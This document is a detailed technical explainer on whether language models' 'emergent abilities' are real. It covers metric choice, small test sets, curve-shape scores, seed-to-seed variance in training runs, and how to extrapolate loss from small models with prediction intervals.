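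A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues picked tasks on which LaMDA seemed to acquire an ability suddenly under multiple-choice accuracy. When they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. Since the models and questions were the same, the metric must have produced the jumps on those tasks. LaMDA also comes in many more sizes than the GPT-3 models available to outsiders, so a smooth curve is stronger evidence here.

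In their last experiments, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved steadily until the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole group of images right. A network that classifies 70% of images correctly gets ten in a row right less than 3% of the time, while one that classifies 99% correctly does so 90% of the time. They noted that the effect was especially strong with few network sizes.

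These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps reported for language models arose this way. An earlier version of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The published version more cautiously calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and adds that large language models may still have real ones.

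### Too few questions

A model's accuracy score on a test with n questions cannot fall between zero and 1/n. On a 50-question test, a model whose true accuracy is 1% has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of getting every question wrong. Researchers who saw that score of zero might conclude that the model lacked the ability, and a larger model's success would then look like a sudden jump.

| Questions | Smallest score above zero | Chance that a model with 1% accuracy scores zero | True accuracy that a score of zero makes unlikely |
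|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.1% | 72% | above 8.9% |
| 50 | 2% | 60% | above 5.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | above 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.7% | above 0.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | almost none | above 0.15% |

The last column gives the accuracy at which a model would score zero only 5% of the time. The first row matches logical arguments, a multiple-choice task that Wei and colleagues count as emergent although it has only 32 questions. The last row matches the arithmetic tests that Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3, which had 2,000 questions each. The 13B model's score of 0.05% on five-digit addition came from a single correct answer.

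Researchers can also measure how rare success is by giving a model many attempts at each question. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) describes a trial with four small models on two BIG-Bench tasks that were hard for them. With up to 10,000 random samples per question, the models answered most questions correctly at least once. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but rare successes can give researchers a success rate to measure and forecast from when an ordinary test gives a score of zero.

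A model can fail a problem many times and still have a small chance of solving it. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which examines claims that models improve by training on their own answers, warns against treating a problem with no successes in 1,408 attempts as impossible for the model. A model with a true success rate of 0.2% would fail all 1,408 attempts about 6% of the time.

On multiple-choice tests, the noise floor, the level at which a test can't tell weak models apart, is near chance instead of zero. With four options and 100 questions, a guessing model scores 25% on average, with a standard error of 4.3 points, so a model would have to score about 34% to be two standard errors above chance. A commenter on *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 forum post, pointed out that many of MMLU's 57 subject tests have only about 100 questions, although one has 1,534. Wei's list counts 51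 of the 57 subjects as separate emergent abilities.

A test at the usual 5% significance level needs about 610 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 30% from guessing. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides a formula for comparing two models, which researchers can also rearrange to find the smallest difference that a fixed number of questions can detect. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions.

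Small tests remain common. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examines comparisons between software agents, including on 48 tasks from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real programs. If two agents differ on m tasks and the same agent wins all of them, the probability of such a result by chance is 2 × (1/2)^m, which first falls below 5% at m = 6. Six tasks out of 48 is 12.5 points, so no smaller gap can be significant at that level. Real agents each win some tasks, and in simulations the true gap had to be 20.7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The same arithmetic applies to neighbouring sizes in a model family. On a 48-question test, a ten-point rise from one size to the next could be noise, and noise could also hide a real rise.

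### Exact answers and partial credit

Wei accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric but argues that emergence still matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. For example, if the right answer is 378 and each digit is a token, token edit distance gives 379 and 978 the same score, although one is off by 1 and the other by 600.

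This reply defends exact match as a measure of usefulness, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues criticise it as a basis for claims about how abilities develop, so both can be right. Partial credit for incomplete attempts may matter little when assessing whether a model can complete a dangerous procedure, but progress below the threshold matters a great deal when assessing whether anyone could have predicted the ability.

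A smooth metric is useful for forecasting only if it helps predict the exact score, and Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly objected that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict when a metric will improve abruptly. For exact match, the formula p^L gives part of an answer, but only if researchers can predict p and the errors are nearly independent.

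Wei also argues that some jumps persist when answers receive partial credit. Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with every available metric, including the partial-credit metrics BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT. BLEU and ROUGE reward words and phrases shared with a reference answer. Performance still rose sharply under every metric.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because partial credit does not guarantee a gradual scale. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so the whole score can be zero if no four-word sequence matches. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even a perfect three-word answer can get zero. In their simulations, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum (a version of ROUGE) both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

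Loss avoids this problem, but lower loss does not always mean that a model is closer to solving the task. For example, on two questions with two options each, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 99% on one and 1% on the other, for an average loss of 2.31. A larger model that gives every option 50% has a loss of 0.69. Both models get half the questions right on average, and the lower loss comes entirely from less extreme probabilities. Wei and colleagues saw signs of this on three multiple-choice tasks, where the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options rose together. Accuracy improved substantially only when the two diverged.

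*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports a similar pattern on six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden improvements. Accuracy rose quickly once perplexity on general text (the exponential of the loss) fell below 8. The models also began to separate correct from incorrect options at that point, so the difference in log-probability between the options is a better sign of approaching success than the loss on the correct option alone.

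### Jumps under continuous metrics

A continuous metric changes only slightly when a model's outputs change slightly, but the outputs themselves may change abruptly with scale. When they do, a continuous metric can show a jump too, as several researchers have found.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots task performance against loss on general text instead of model size. On certain tasks, performance began to rise only after loss fell below a threshold, whether or not the metric was continuous. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) also reports emergence under both continuous and discontinuous metrics on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Because loss changes so little across a gap in model size, the loss at which performance starts to rise is not enough alone to determine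 how wide a range of parameter counts the rise covers.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, replaced exact match on an addition task with the largest loss on any token in the answer. This measure still requires every token to be good, but it has no cutoff between right and wrong. The small models they trained still fell into separate groups of successes and failures, so the cutoff was not the only cause of the split.

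Smooth metrics can also hide a change that matters. Three models can each get 80% of tokens right on five-token answers yet differ in exact match, the share of answers that are fully right. A model that makes independent errors scores 33%. One that gets every token wrong in a fifth of its answers and none wrong in the rest scores 80%. One that makes exactly one error in every answer scores 0%. All three average one wrong token per answer, so counting wrong tokens would show no difference between them. If a larger model stopped making one systematic mistake, such as failing to carry in addition, exact match could rise from 0% to 100% while the average number of wrong tokens fell only from one to zero.

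Loss on general text can hide even more. Suppose a skill affects one token in a thousand, and a larger model reduces the loss on those tokens from 4.6 to 0.1. This lowers the average loss over all tokens by only 0.0045. Overall loss can therefore fall smoothly even when particular skills change abruptly.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) says that Schaeffer and colleagues showed that apparent emergence largely disappears under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some cases but not all. The second reading fits the evidence better. Some jumps on the LaMDA tasks came from the metric, as rescoring showed, but the results on MMLU and CommonsenseQA show that the metric alone does not explain every jump.

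### Scoring the shape of a whole curve

Researchers also reduce entire scaling curves to a single number, so that they can sort hundreds of tasks without looking at each graph. The creators of BIG-Bench introduced two such measures, linearity and breakthroughness. Both start with the difference between the highest and lowest scores, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. They then divide it by a typical step between neighbouring sizes:

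linearity = difference / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = difference / √(median of the squared steps)

Breakthroughness relies on the fact that one large step barely affects the median. If performance is flat except for one jump, the median step is tiny and the ratio is large. Schaeffer and colleagues used this formula in their BIG-Bench analysis and called it the "emergence score".

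Neither formula contains the model sizes themselves, only their order, so the results depend on how closely spaced the sizes are. Take an invented task on which accuracy follows a smooth logistic curve:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + (32B/N)^2.1)

The midpoint is at 32B, and the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 2.1 each time N grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). Two teams test this curve without noise from 1B to 512B, one using sizes eight-fold apart and the other using sizes two-fold apart.

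| Spacing | Number of sizes | Steps between neighbours, in points | Median step | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 4 | 5.1, 75.9, 18.6 | 18.6 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| 2-fold | 10 | 0.2, 1.0, 3.9, 13.8, 31.1, 31.1, 13.8, 3.9, 1.0 | 3.9 | 25.5 | 6.2 |

The team with more sizes sees the gradual rise much more clearly, yet its data give almost five times the breakthroughness. The total difference is nearly 100 points for both teams, but closer spacing puts more of the steps in the flat stretches at either end. This shrinks the median step from 18.6 to 3.9 points, so the ratio of the total difference to the median step grows. Linearity also rises, so the same curve scores as both more sudden and more linear. A perfectly straight line scores 3 on both measures with four evenly spaced sizes and 9 with ten.

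Breakthroughness also depends on which sizes are tested. If the first team had tested 4B, 32B, 256B and 2,048B, two of the three steps would have been about 49 points and breakthroughness would have been 2.0. With only three sizes, as in the PaLM family, the two measures are always equal because the median of two numbers is their mean, so breakthroughness calculated for PaLM alone cannot distinguish sudden improvements from linear ones.

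Breakthroughness also depends on noise in the scores. When a curve is flat apart from one jump, the median step is mostly random variation. Adding test questions reduces that variation and raises breakthroughness, even if the models are the same. Comparing tasks therefore makes sense only when they have the same model sizes and similar amounts of noise.

PaLM's developers instead drew a straight line through a task's scores at 8B and 62B on a logarithmic size axis and extended it to 540B. They treated the amount by which the actual score exceeded the line as the discontinuity. This measures only how much faster performance rose from 62B to 540B than from 8B to 62B, not whether the curve has a break.

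Smooth S-shaped curves can easily produce large discontinuities. If the logistic curve above had its midpoint at 200B, accuracy would be 0.1% at 8B, 7.9% at 62B and 89% at 540B. The line predicts 16% at 540B, so the discontinuity is 73 points. With the midpoint at 32B, the line predicts an impossible 159% and the discontinuity is about minus 60 points. The two curves are equally smooth and steep, and differ only in where the tested sizes fall relative to the midpoint.

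*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* found that a task's improvement from PaLM 8B to 62B explained only 4% of the variation in its improvement from 62B to 540B. This result does not show that abilities jump, because the same effect could produce a weak correlation in a mixture of tasks that all improve smoothly. The logistic curve with its midpoint at 32B gains 75 points across the first gap and 20 across the second. The one with its midpoint at 200B gains 8 and then 81, and a curve with its midpoint at 5,000B gains almost nothing in either gap.

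Labelling curves by eye avoids these formulas but still requires judgement. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, and two of them agreed on every task labelled emergent. They acknowledge that the result depends on what counts as near chance. Schaeffer and colleagues present the periodic elements task as a published emergent ability, citing the BIG-Bench paper, but Wei and colleagues list it among the tasks that improve smoothly.

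### Searching many curves for jumps

If researchers examine enough curves, chance alone can produce some convincing jumps. On a four-option test with 50 questions, a model that guesses at random scores 40% or more about 1.4% of the time. Across 210 such tasks, it would score that high on about three. If the lucky score belongs to the largest model and the smaller models score near 25%, the graph looks like a clear case of an emergent ability.

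The number of possible comparisons grows quickly when researchers can choose among metrics and model families. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 BIG-Bench tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten families. They put the total at around a million combinations, but these figures multiply to 88,000. Even that is probably too high, since many metrics suit only particular tasks, such as tests of gender bias. The combinations also overlap, because different metrics often score the same answers.

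Still, with tens of thousands of overlapping comparisons, some gaps could easily arise by chance. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 210 tasks with 48 questions each, this raises the minimum number of disagreements between two models, all favoring the same model, from six to 14, and the smallest significant gap from 12.5 points to 29.

Chance is unlikely to explain most of the published list of emergent tasks. Wei and colleagues labelled 67 of 210 tasks as emergent, far more than the three or so in the example above. Wei accepts that noise may explain some emergent abilities but considers many others solid. Chance is more likely to mislead readers when someone searches a benchmark for its most dramatic curve and presents only that one.

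Retesting the same models on new questions would expose many false jumps, because a guessing model that scored 40% once has only a 1.4% chance of doing so again. Retesting would not show whether another model of the same size, trained with a different seed, would score as high.

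## Chance differences between training runs of the same size

A language model starts training with random parameters and reads its training text in a random order. The seed, a number chosen before training, fixes both. A different seed gives a different model, even if the size, the data and all other settings stay the same. Training is expensive, so most developers train only one model per size. Each point on a typical scaling curve is therefore one result from the range that different seeds could give.

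### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao and colleagues measured the range directly by training 250 small models of each size on a counting task and 200 on an addition task. In the counting task, a model receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. The tests used longer problems than any in the training examples, with 60 numbers instead of at most 30 for counting, and 40 digits instead of at most 35 for addition.

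The researchers varied the models' width (how much each layer can process at once) and depth (the number of layers) separately. The largest model would have about 50M parameters if its layers had standard proportions. Each addition model answered 64,000 test problems, so the choice of questions could change a score by only a few tenths of a point.

Zhao and colleagues then drew one scaling curve per seed, as if they had trained only one model at each size. On the counting task, the curve for seed 93 stayed low and then jumped, while the curve for seed 205 rose almost in a straight line. These are extreme cases, chosen because they had the highest breakthroughness and the highest linearity, respectively. The same seed gives unrelated starting parameters at different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

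The curves differ so much because the results at many sizes were bimodal, meaning that they fell into two clusters. Some models solved most of the long problems, others solved almost none, and few were in between. A curve jumps when the model at one size falls in the low cluster and the model at the next size falls in the high one. It rises smoothly when models at successive sizes fall in the same cluster and that cluster gradually improves.

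The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the largest loss on any token, or with the lowest probability the model gave to any correct token. They were less distinct for counting, where the failed runs' losses were more spread out.

### Gradual changes behind a sudden jump

When results form two clusters, the average depends on how many runs succeed and how well each group does:

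mean accuracy = q × m + (1 − q) × f

Here q is the share of runs that succeed, m is their mean accuracy, and f is the mean accuracy of the rest. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score zero. If q rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next, mean accuracy rises from 36% to 54%, but the mode, or most common result, jumps from zero to 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size is more likely to see this jump than any other pair of results.

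Zhao and colleagues found this pattern on the addition task. The mode rose abruptly at a certain width or depth. The mean rose more gradually, as did the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the mean accuracy of those runs.

In one case, addition, the change was abrupt even across hundreds of seeds. No model succeeded at the smallest sizes, but a separate cluster of successful models appeared at a width of two attention heads or a depth of three layers. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens.) Zhao and colleagues interpret this point as the minimum capacity for the task. The exact depth is uncertain because they also describe two-layer addition models as strongly bimodal in their appendix.

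The smallest size at which a model could learn the task was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably see a failure between these two sizes and conclude that the model was too small. The threshold intervals from single runs therefore cannot distinguish the smallest size at which a model can learn a task from the smallest size at which it usually does.

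When the researchers widened four-layer models on the counting task, mean accuracy fell before it rose again. The models that scored above 50% kept improving on average, but over some range of widths fewer models reached that level. The assumption that performance never falls with scale can therefore be wrong for the average across all runs even when it holds for the successful ones.

In another experiment, larger models' scores fell into separate clusters, but smaller models' scores did not. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models per setting to turn English statements into questions and tested whether they moved the right verb. Most three-layer models scored around 70% and applied no rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule, which was to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence.

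### Evidence from pretrained models

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took two existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained all of each model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 restarts per mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the 1.5B experiments.

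With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 0.5B models scored near zero. Guessing would have given 25%, so these models had failed to produce answers in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, one cluster of models scored near zero and another scored 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around chance or better. The 1.5B models already reached that level consistently at 10%, and they split into clusters at lower percentages.

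The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The models' training loss, however, formed one smooth cluster, so a model can have normal training loss without having learned a particular skill.

These restarts only approximate full retraining. Every run kept most of the same pretrained network, so the experiment leaves out differences that arise earlier in training. The models mainly relearned an answer format and did not recover their original MMLU scores. The comparison between sizes is also uneven, because the 1.5B models went through the data five times and the 0.5B models only twice.

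In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models trained from scratch at five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters, with ten seeds per size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, one of the tasks tested, while all ten did at each of the two largest sizes, 160M and 410M. Ten successes out of ten are good evidence that most runs succeed, but a true success rate of 75% would still produce them about 6% of the time.

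When a model learned the task also varied with the seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average. This may be why success rates can rise gradually with size even though each model learns the task abruptly, because training stops at a fixed step and some small models may not have learned the task by then. Baherwani and colleagues tested simple tasks, mostly with a single prompt each, on models of at most 1B parameters, so the same may not hold for more complex abilities.

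### One run at each of three sizes

Take an invented ability that a small model learns in 20% of runs, a medium one in 50% and a large one in 80%. The success rate rises steadily. A developer who trains one model at each size will get one of these results:

| Small | Medium | Large | Probability | Scaling curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | succeeds | 32% | one jump, after medium |
| fails | succeeds | succeeds | 32% | one jump, after small |
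| fails | fails | fails | 8% | flat |
| succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | 8% | flat |
| fails | succeeds | fails | 8% | rises, then falls |
| succeeds | fails | succeeds | 8% | falls, then rises |
| succeeds | fails | fails | 2% | falls |
| succeeds | succeeds | fails | 2% | falls |

In 64% of such families, the curve shows one clean jump, which is equally likely to come before or after the medium size. In 20%, a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded. Two developers who used the same recipe could publish different thresholds for the ability without either making a mistake.

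Now suppose that the small model failed, the large one succeeded, and nobody trained the medium one. The estimate for the medium size should be a distribution, in this case a 50% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure, because almost no actual model would get an interpolated score halfway between the two.

Training more sizes once each doesn't reveal that distribution. If the developer adds two sizes with success rates of 35% and 65%, the probability of one clean jump drops from 64% to 42%, and the probability that the curve falls somewhere rises from 20% to 55%. Researchers could still estimate the success rate by pooling single runs at many closely spaced sizes, but only if neighbouring sizes have similar rates.

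### How much ordinary training runs differ

Loss on general text usually differs little between seeds. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.0027 across five runs of a 50M model. In the artificial loss formula used earlier for interpolation, doubling the size of a 50M model lowers the loss by about 0.32, more than a hundred times that standard deviation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a larger standard deviation, 0.0082, for 300M models trained on only 200M tokens. The standard deviation was almost as large when only the starting parameters or only the data order changed.

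These figures come from well-chosen training settings. In the OpenEuroLLM runs, the variation was up to three times larger with high learning rates or small batches. *Straight to Zero* (2025) likewise found little variation among 111M models except at the highest learning rate, where the loss sometimes spiked and did not fully recover.

Loss can also split into two groups when some runs fail. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) includes one set of four runs that used data with added noise and differed only in their seeds. Two diverged and two stayed stable. None of the 20 runs on clean data diverged at any size studied.

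Task scores vary more, and the amount of variation differs greatly from test to test. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7B models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting parameters. The last column below, calculated from their standard deviations, gives the range that would contain 95% of the differences between two such models if the scores were normally distributed.

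| Test | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs | Likely difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 points | up to 0.3 points |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | up to 1.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.52 | up to 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science exams) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | up to 2.4 |
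| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | up to 4.9 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 | up to 5.7 |

A one-point rise on HellaSwag between neighbouring model sizes is unlikely to come from the random seed, but a four-point rise on HumanEval could. This is partly because some benchmarks have fewer questions than others. On a small benchmark such as COPA, one standard deviation across seeds is a difference of only two questions.

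Low variation can also mean that no model has learned the task yet. The ten models scored 25.9% on MMLU on average, close to chance, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13B model for longer, its MMLU performance jumped at around 800 billion tokens, whether measured by accuracy or by a continuous metric. They trained only one such model, so the timing could still vary widely between seeds.

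Other studies also find that stability depends on the test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares 1.3B-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. HellaSwag scores were relatively stable, but accuracy on other benchmarks varied greatly, even with the data order fixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average downstream score varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, while the score on BLiMP, a test of grammar, varied by 1.6. The training method being studied appeared to lower BLiMP scores with one seed and raise them with another.

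van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained most of the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues later examined. Average accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, with two exceptions among the ten 410M runs. Both had loss spikes and ended with unusually low scores. With a single 410M model, there would have been a one-in-five chance of getting one of these outliers and seeing a misleading drop in the scaling curve.

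Models trained with different seeds also had similar average scores but answered many questions differently. Their agreement settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a four-option test where the models choose each option equally often, that means they give the same answer to about 63% of the questions. Stable benchmark averages are therefore compatible with the random successes and failures on single prompts that Baherwani and colleagues found in the same models.

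### More seeds or more sizes

For predicting loss, training extra model sizes is usually a better use of compute than repeating the same size. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from data on 485 models. They found that one unusual run could make a fit inaccurate, and that checking each model against the others did not reliably identify that run. They recommend training more models, each with a different size and seed, and consider five models a safe number.

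Their advice works because a fitted curve averages out chance differences across sizes. Suppose that loss follows a straight line on logarithmic axes and every run has a random error with standard deviation σ. The standard error of the slope is then

σ / √(sum of squared distances from the average size)

with distances in doublings. Four models one doubling apart give a standard error of 0.45σ. Two models at each end of the same range give 0.33σ, which is more precise, but they cannot show whether the line bends. The four sizes can, although a bend may be hard to distinguish from noise unless the researchers know σ.

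Repeating training runs of the smallest models is a way to estimate σ with little compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one 1B run takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134M or 1,024 at 34M, if training data grows in proportion to model size. But the risk of outliers or divergence can be higher in larger models than the noise in small ones suggests. Both outliers among the Pythia models were at the largest size with repeated runs, and in the experiments with noisy data, larger models were more likely to diverge.

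New seeds also can't correct badly chosen training settings. Repeating a badly tuned small model makes the estimate of its loss more precise, but that loss is still higher than a well-tuned model of the same size would reach. Lourie and colleagues kept the seeds fixed and varied settings such as the learning rate. Only 7.9% of their random choices came close to the best loss at 4M parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134M.

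Instead of repeating a run, researchers can save compute by comparing the last few checkpoints of a single run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses this method to find benchmarks with unstable scores, such as the reading test BoolQ. But the checkpoints share a seed, so if the run failed to learn a skill, they will probably all lack it.

The random seed matters most for abilities that some runs learn and others don't, particularly near the model size where scores start to rise. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard error of 16 percentage points if five succeed. One clear success shows that a model of that size can learn the task, but one failure is weak evidence that it can't, because a failure is unsurprising unless the success rate is above about 95%.

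GPT-3's gap between 13B and 175B parameters illustrates the choice between repeating a size and training a new one. OpenAI could have trained the 13B model three more times with the compute needed for one 48B model. If all four 13B models had failed at four-digit addition, the chance of a 13B training run producing a model that could do it might still plausibly have been as high as 50%, since four runs would then all fail about 6% of the time. One successful 48B model would have shown that 48B was large enough, though a failure would have been only weak evidence that it was too small.

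## Extrapolating training loss from a few small models

A forecast beyond the tested sizes depends entirely on a formula fitted to smaller models, because there is no larger model to limit the estimate. Loss is the easiest quantity to forecast this way. The best forecasts have come within 0.2% of a large run's loss, but others have missed by more than 10%.

### A power law with a floor

A plain power law eventually predicts a loss close to zero. That is impossible, because nobody can guess every next word of a text. Researchers therefore add a constant:

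L = E + A / C^α

C is training compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A and α determine how large the rest of the loss is and how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. This formula makes sense only if the developer divides compute between parameters and training tokens by the same rule at every budget. The Chinchilla formula used earlier for interpolation, L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β, works without such a rule because it has separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D).

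If the developer always divides compute between parameters and training tokens to minimize loss, the Chinchilla formula reduces to the compute formula, with an exponent of αβ/(α + β). When α and β are both 0.31, that exponent is 0.155, and ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor.

The floor has little effect on predicted loss among small models but a large effect far beyond them. For example, with invented losses of 3.60, 3.05 and 2.66 at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs, the best straight line on logarithmic axes, which has no floor, gives a loss of 1.96 at 10²³ FLOPs, while the compute formula, which has one, gives 2.19. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers switch between the two kinds of fit on real data, and warns that the fit without a floor underestimates loss at very large compute.

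### Why three sizes leave nothing to test

A straight line has two constants, the compute formula has three, and the Chinchilla formula has five. The losses at three compute budgets therefore determine the compute formula exactly, provided that the loss falls by less from the second budget to the third than from the first to the second. The curve passes through all three points whether or not the formula is right, so testing the formula requires a fourth run.

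An exact fit also turns small errors into large ones. For three budgets spaced by equal ratios, with losses L₁, L₂ and L₃, the floor is

E = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

The denominator is a small difference between large numbers. In the invented example it is only 0.16, so an error of 0.01 in the middle loss moves the floor a long way:

| Loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs | Floor E | Exponent α | Forecast at 10²³ FLOPs |
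|---|---|---|---|
| 3.04 | 1.86 | 0.168 | 2.23 |
| 3.05 | 1.71 | 0.149 | 2.19 |
| 3.06 | 1.52 | 0.130 | 2.14 |

An error of 0.3% in one loss changes the forecast by about 2% and the floor by about 10%. The forecast changes less because a fitted curve with a lower floor also approaches it more slowly, and these two effects nearly cancel over a limited extrapolation distance.

Fitting the Chinchilla formula requires at least five runs that vary parameters and tokens independently. All the Gopher models trained on the same number of tokens, so B/D^β is constant for that family and a fit can't separate it from the floor. If a developer gives every model 20 tokens per parameter, A/N^α and B/D^β both depend only on N, and a fit can hardly tell them apart when their exponents are similar.

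### How wide the prediction interval is

Suppose for a moment that the floor is known. The logarithm of the loss above the floor is then a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and standard statistics gives an interval for a new run:

forecast ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)² / S)

Here n is the number of runs in the fit, x is log₁₀ of compute, x̄ is its average over those runs, and x* is its value for the new run. S is the sum of (x − x̄)² over the runs in the fit. The residual standard deviation s measures how far the runs scatter around the line. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, and is large when n is small because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the scatter.

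Four runs at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs have an average x of 19.5, and S is 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. A run at 10²³ lies 3.5 units from the average, so the last term under the root is 12.25/5 = 2.45. The root of 1 + 0.25 + 2.45 is 1.92. With two degrees of freedom, t is 4.30 for a 95% interval, so the interval is ±8.3 residual standard deviations.

| Runs in the fit | Forecast at | Square root | t | 95% interval |
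|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ | 10^19.5 (the centre) | 1.12 | 4.30 | ±4.8 s |
| Four, 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ | 10²³ | 1.92 | 4.30 | ±8.3 s |
| Eight, 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ | 10²³ | 1.65 | 2.45 | ±4.0 s |
| Five, 10¹⁸ to 10²² | 10²³ | 1.45 | 3.18 | ±4.6 s |

Much of the interval's width comes from estimating the scatter from only four runs, rather than from the distance to the target. Even at the centre of those runs, where the estimate is an interpolation, the interval is ±4.8 s. A researcher who already knew s from many repeated small runs could replace the multiplier 4.30 with 1.96, which would shrink the interval at 10²³ to ±3.8 s without training a model of another size.

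Extra runs inside the range also take little compute. Eight evenly spaced runs take about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs in total, compared with 1.1 × 10²¹ for the four, and they halve the interval. Adding a fifth run at 10²² FLOPs to the four instead raises the total to 1.1 × 10²² and gives a slightly wider interval than the eight runs do, but it also tests the formula ten times closer to the target.

To turn these figures into losses, suppose s is 0.5% of the loss above the floor. In the invented example, the forecast at 10²³ is 2.19 and the floor is 1.71, so the loss above the floor is 0.48. An interval of ±8.3 s is then about ±0.02, or less than 1% of the whole loss. The true uncertainty is larger if the floor has to be estimated from the same four runs.

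All of this assumes that the functional form is right. The calculation accounts for scatter around the line and for small errors in the line itself, but not for a curve that bends beyond the last tested run. The two forecasts above, 1.96 and 2.19, come from the same three losses, and repeating the training runs at those budgets would not close the gap between them.

### Intervals that are too narrow

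Published intervals often leave out some of these sources of error. One common method is the bootstrap, in which researchers draw random samples from their runs, refit the formula to each sample, and report how much the forecasts vary. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this measures the uncertainty of the curve but not the scatter of a new run around it, so the interval is too narrow. The 1 under the root in the formula above represents that scatter. Leaving it out more than halves the interval at the centre of the four-run range, but narrows it by only about 15% at 10²³, where most of the uncertainty comes from the curve.

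The bootstrap has a worse problem with four runs, because about a third of the samples contain at most two distinct runs, too few to determine three constants.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, tested ordinary intervals in a simulation modeled on the Pythia family. Nominal 95% intervals had only 61% joint coverage at scales beyond the fitted range. Joint coverage is a strict standard if it requires every held-out loss to fall inside its interval. Three independent intervals that each held 95% of the time would all hold only 86% of the time. But forecasts from one curve tend to miss together, so the strict standard probably explains only part of the shortfall.

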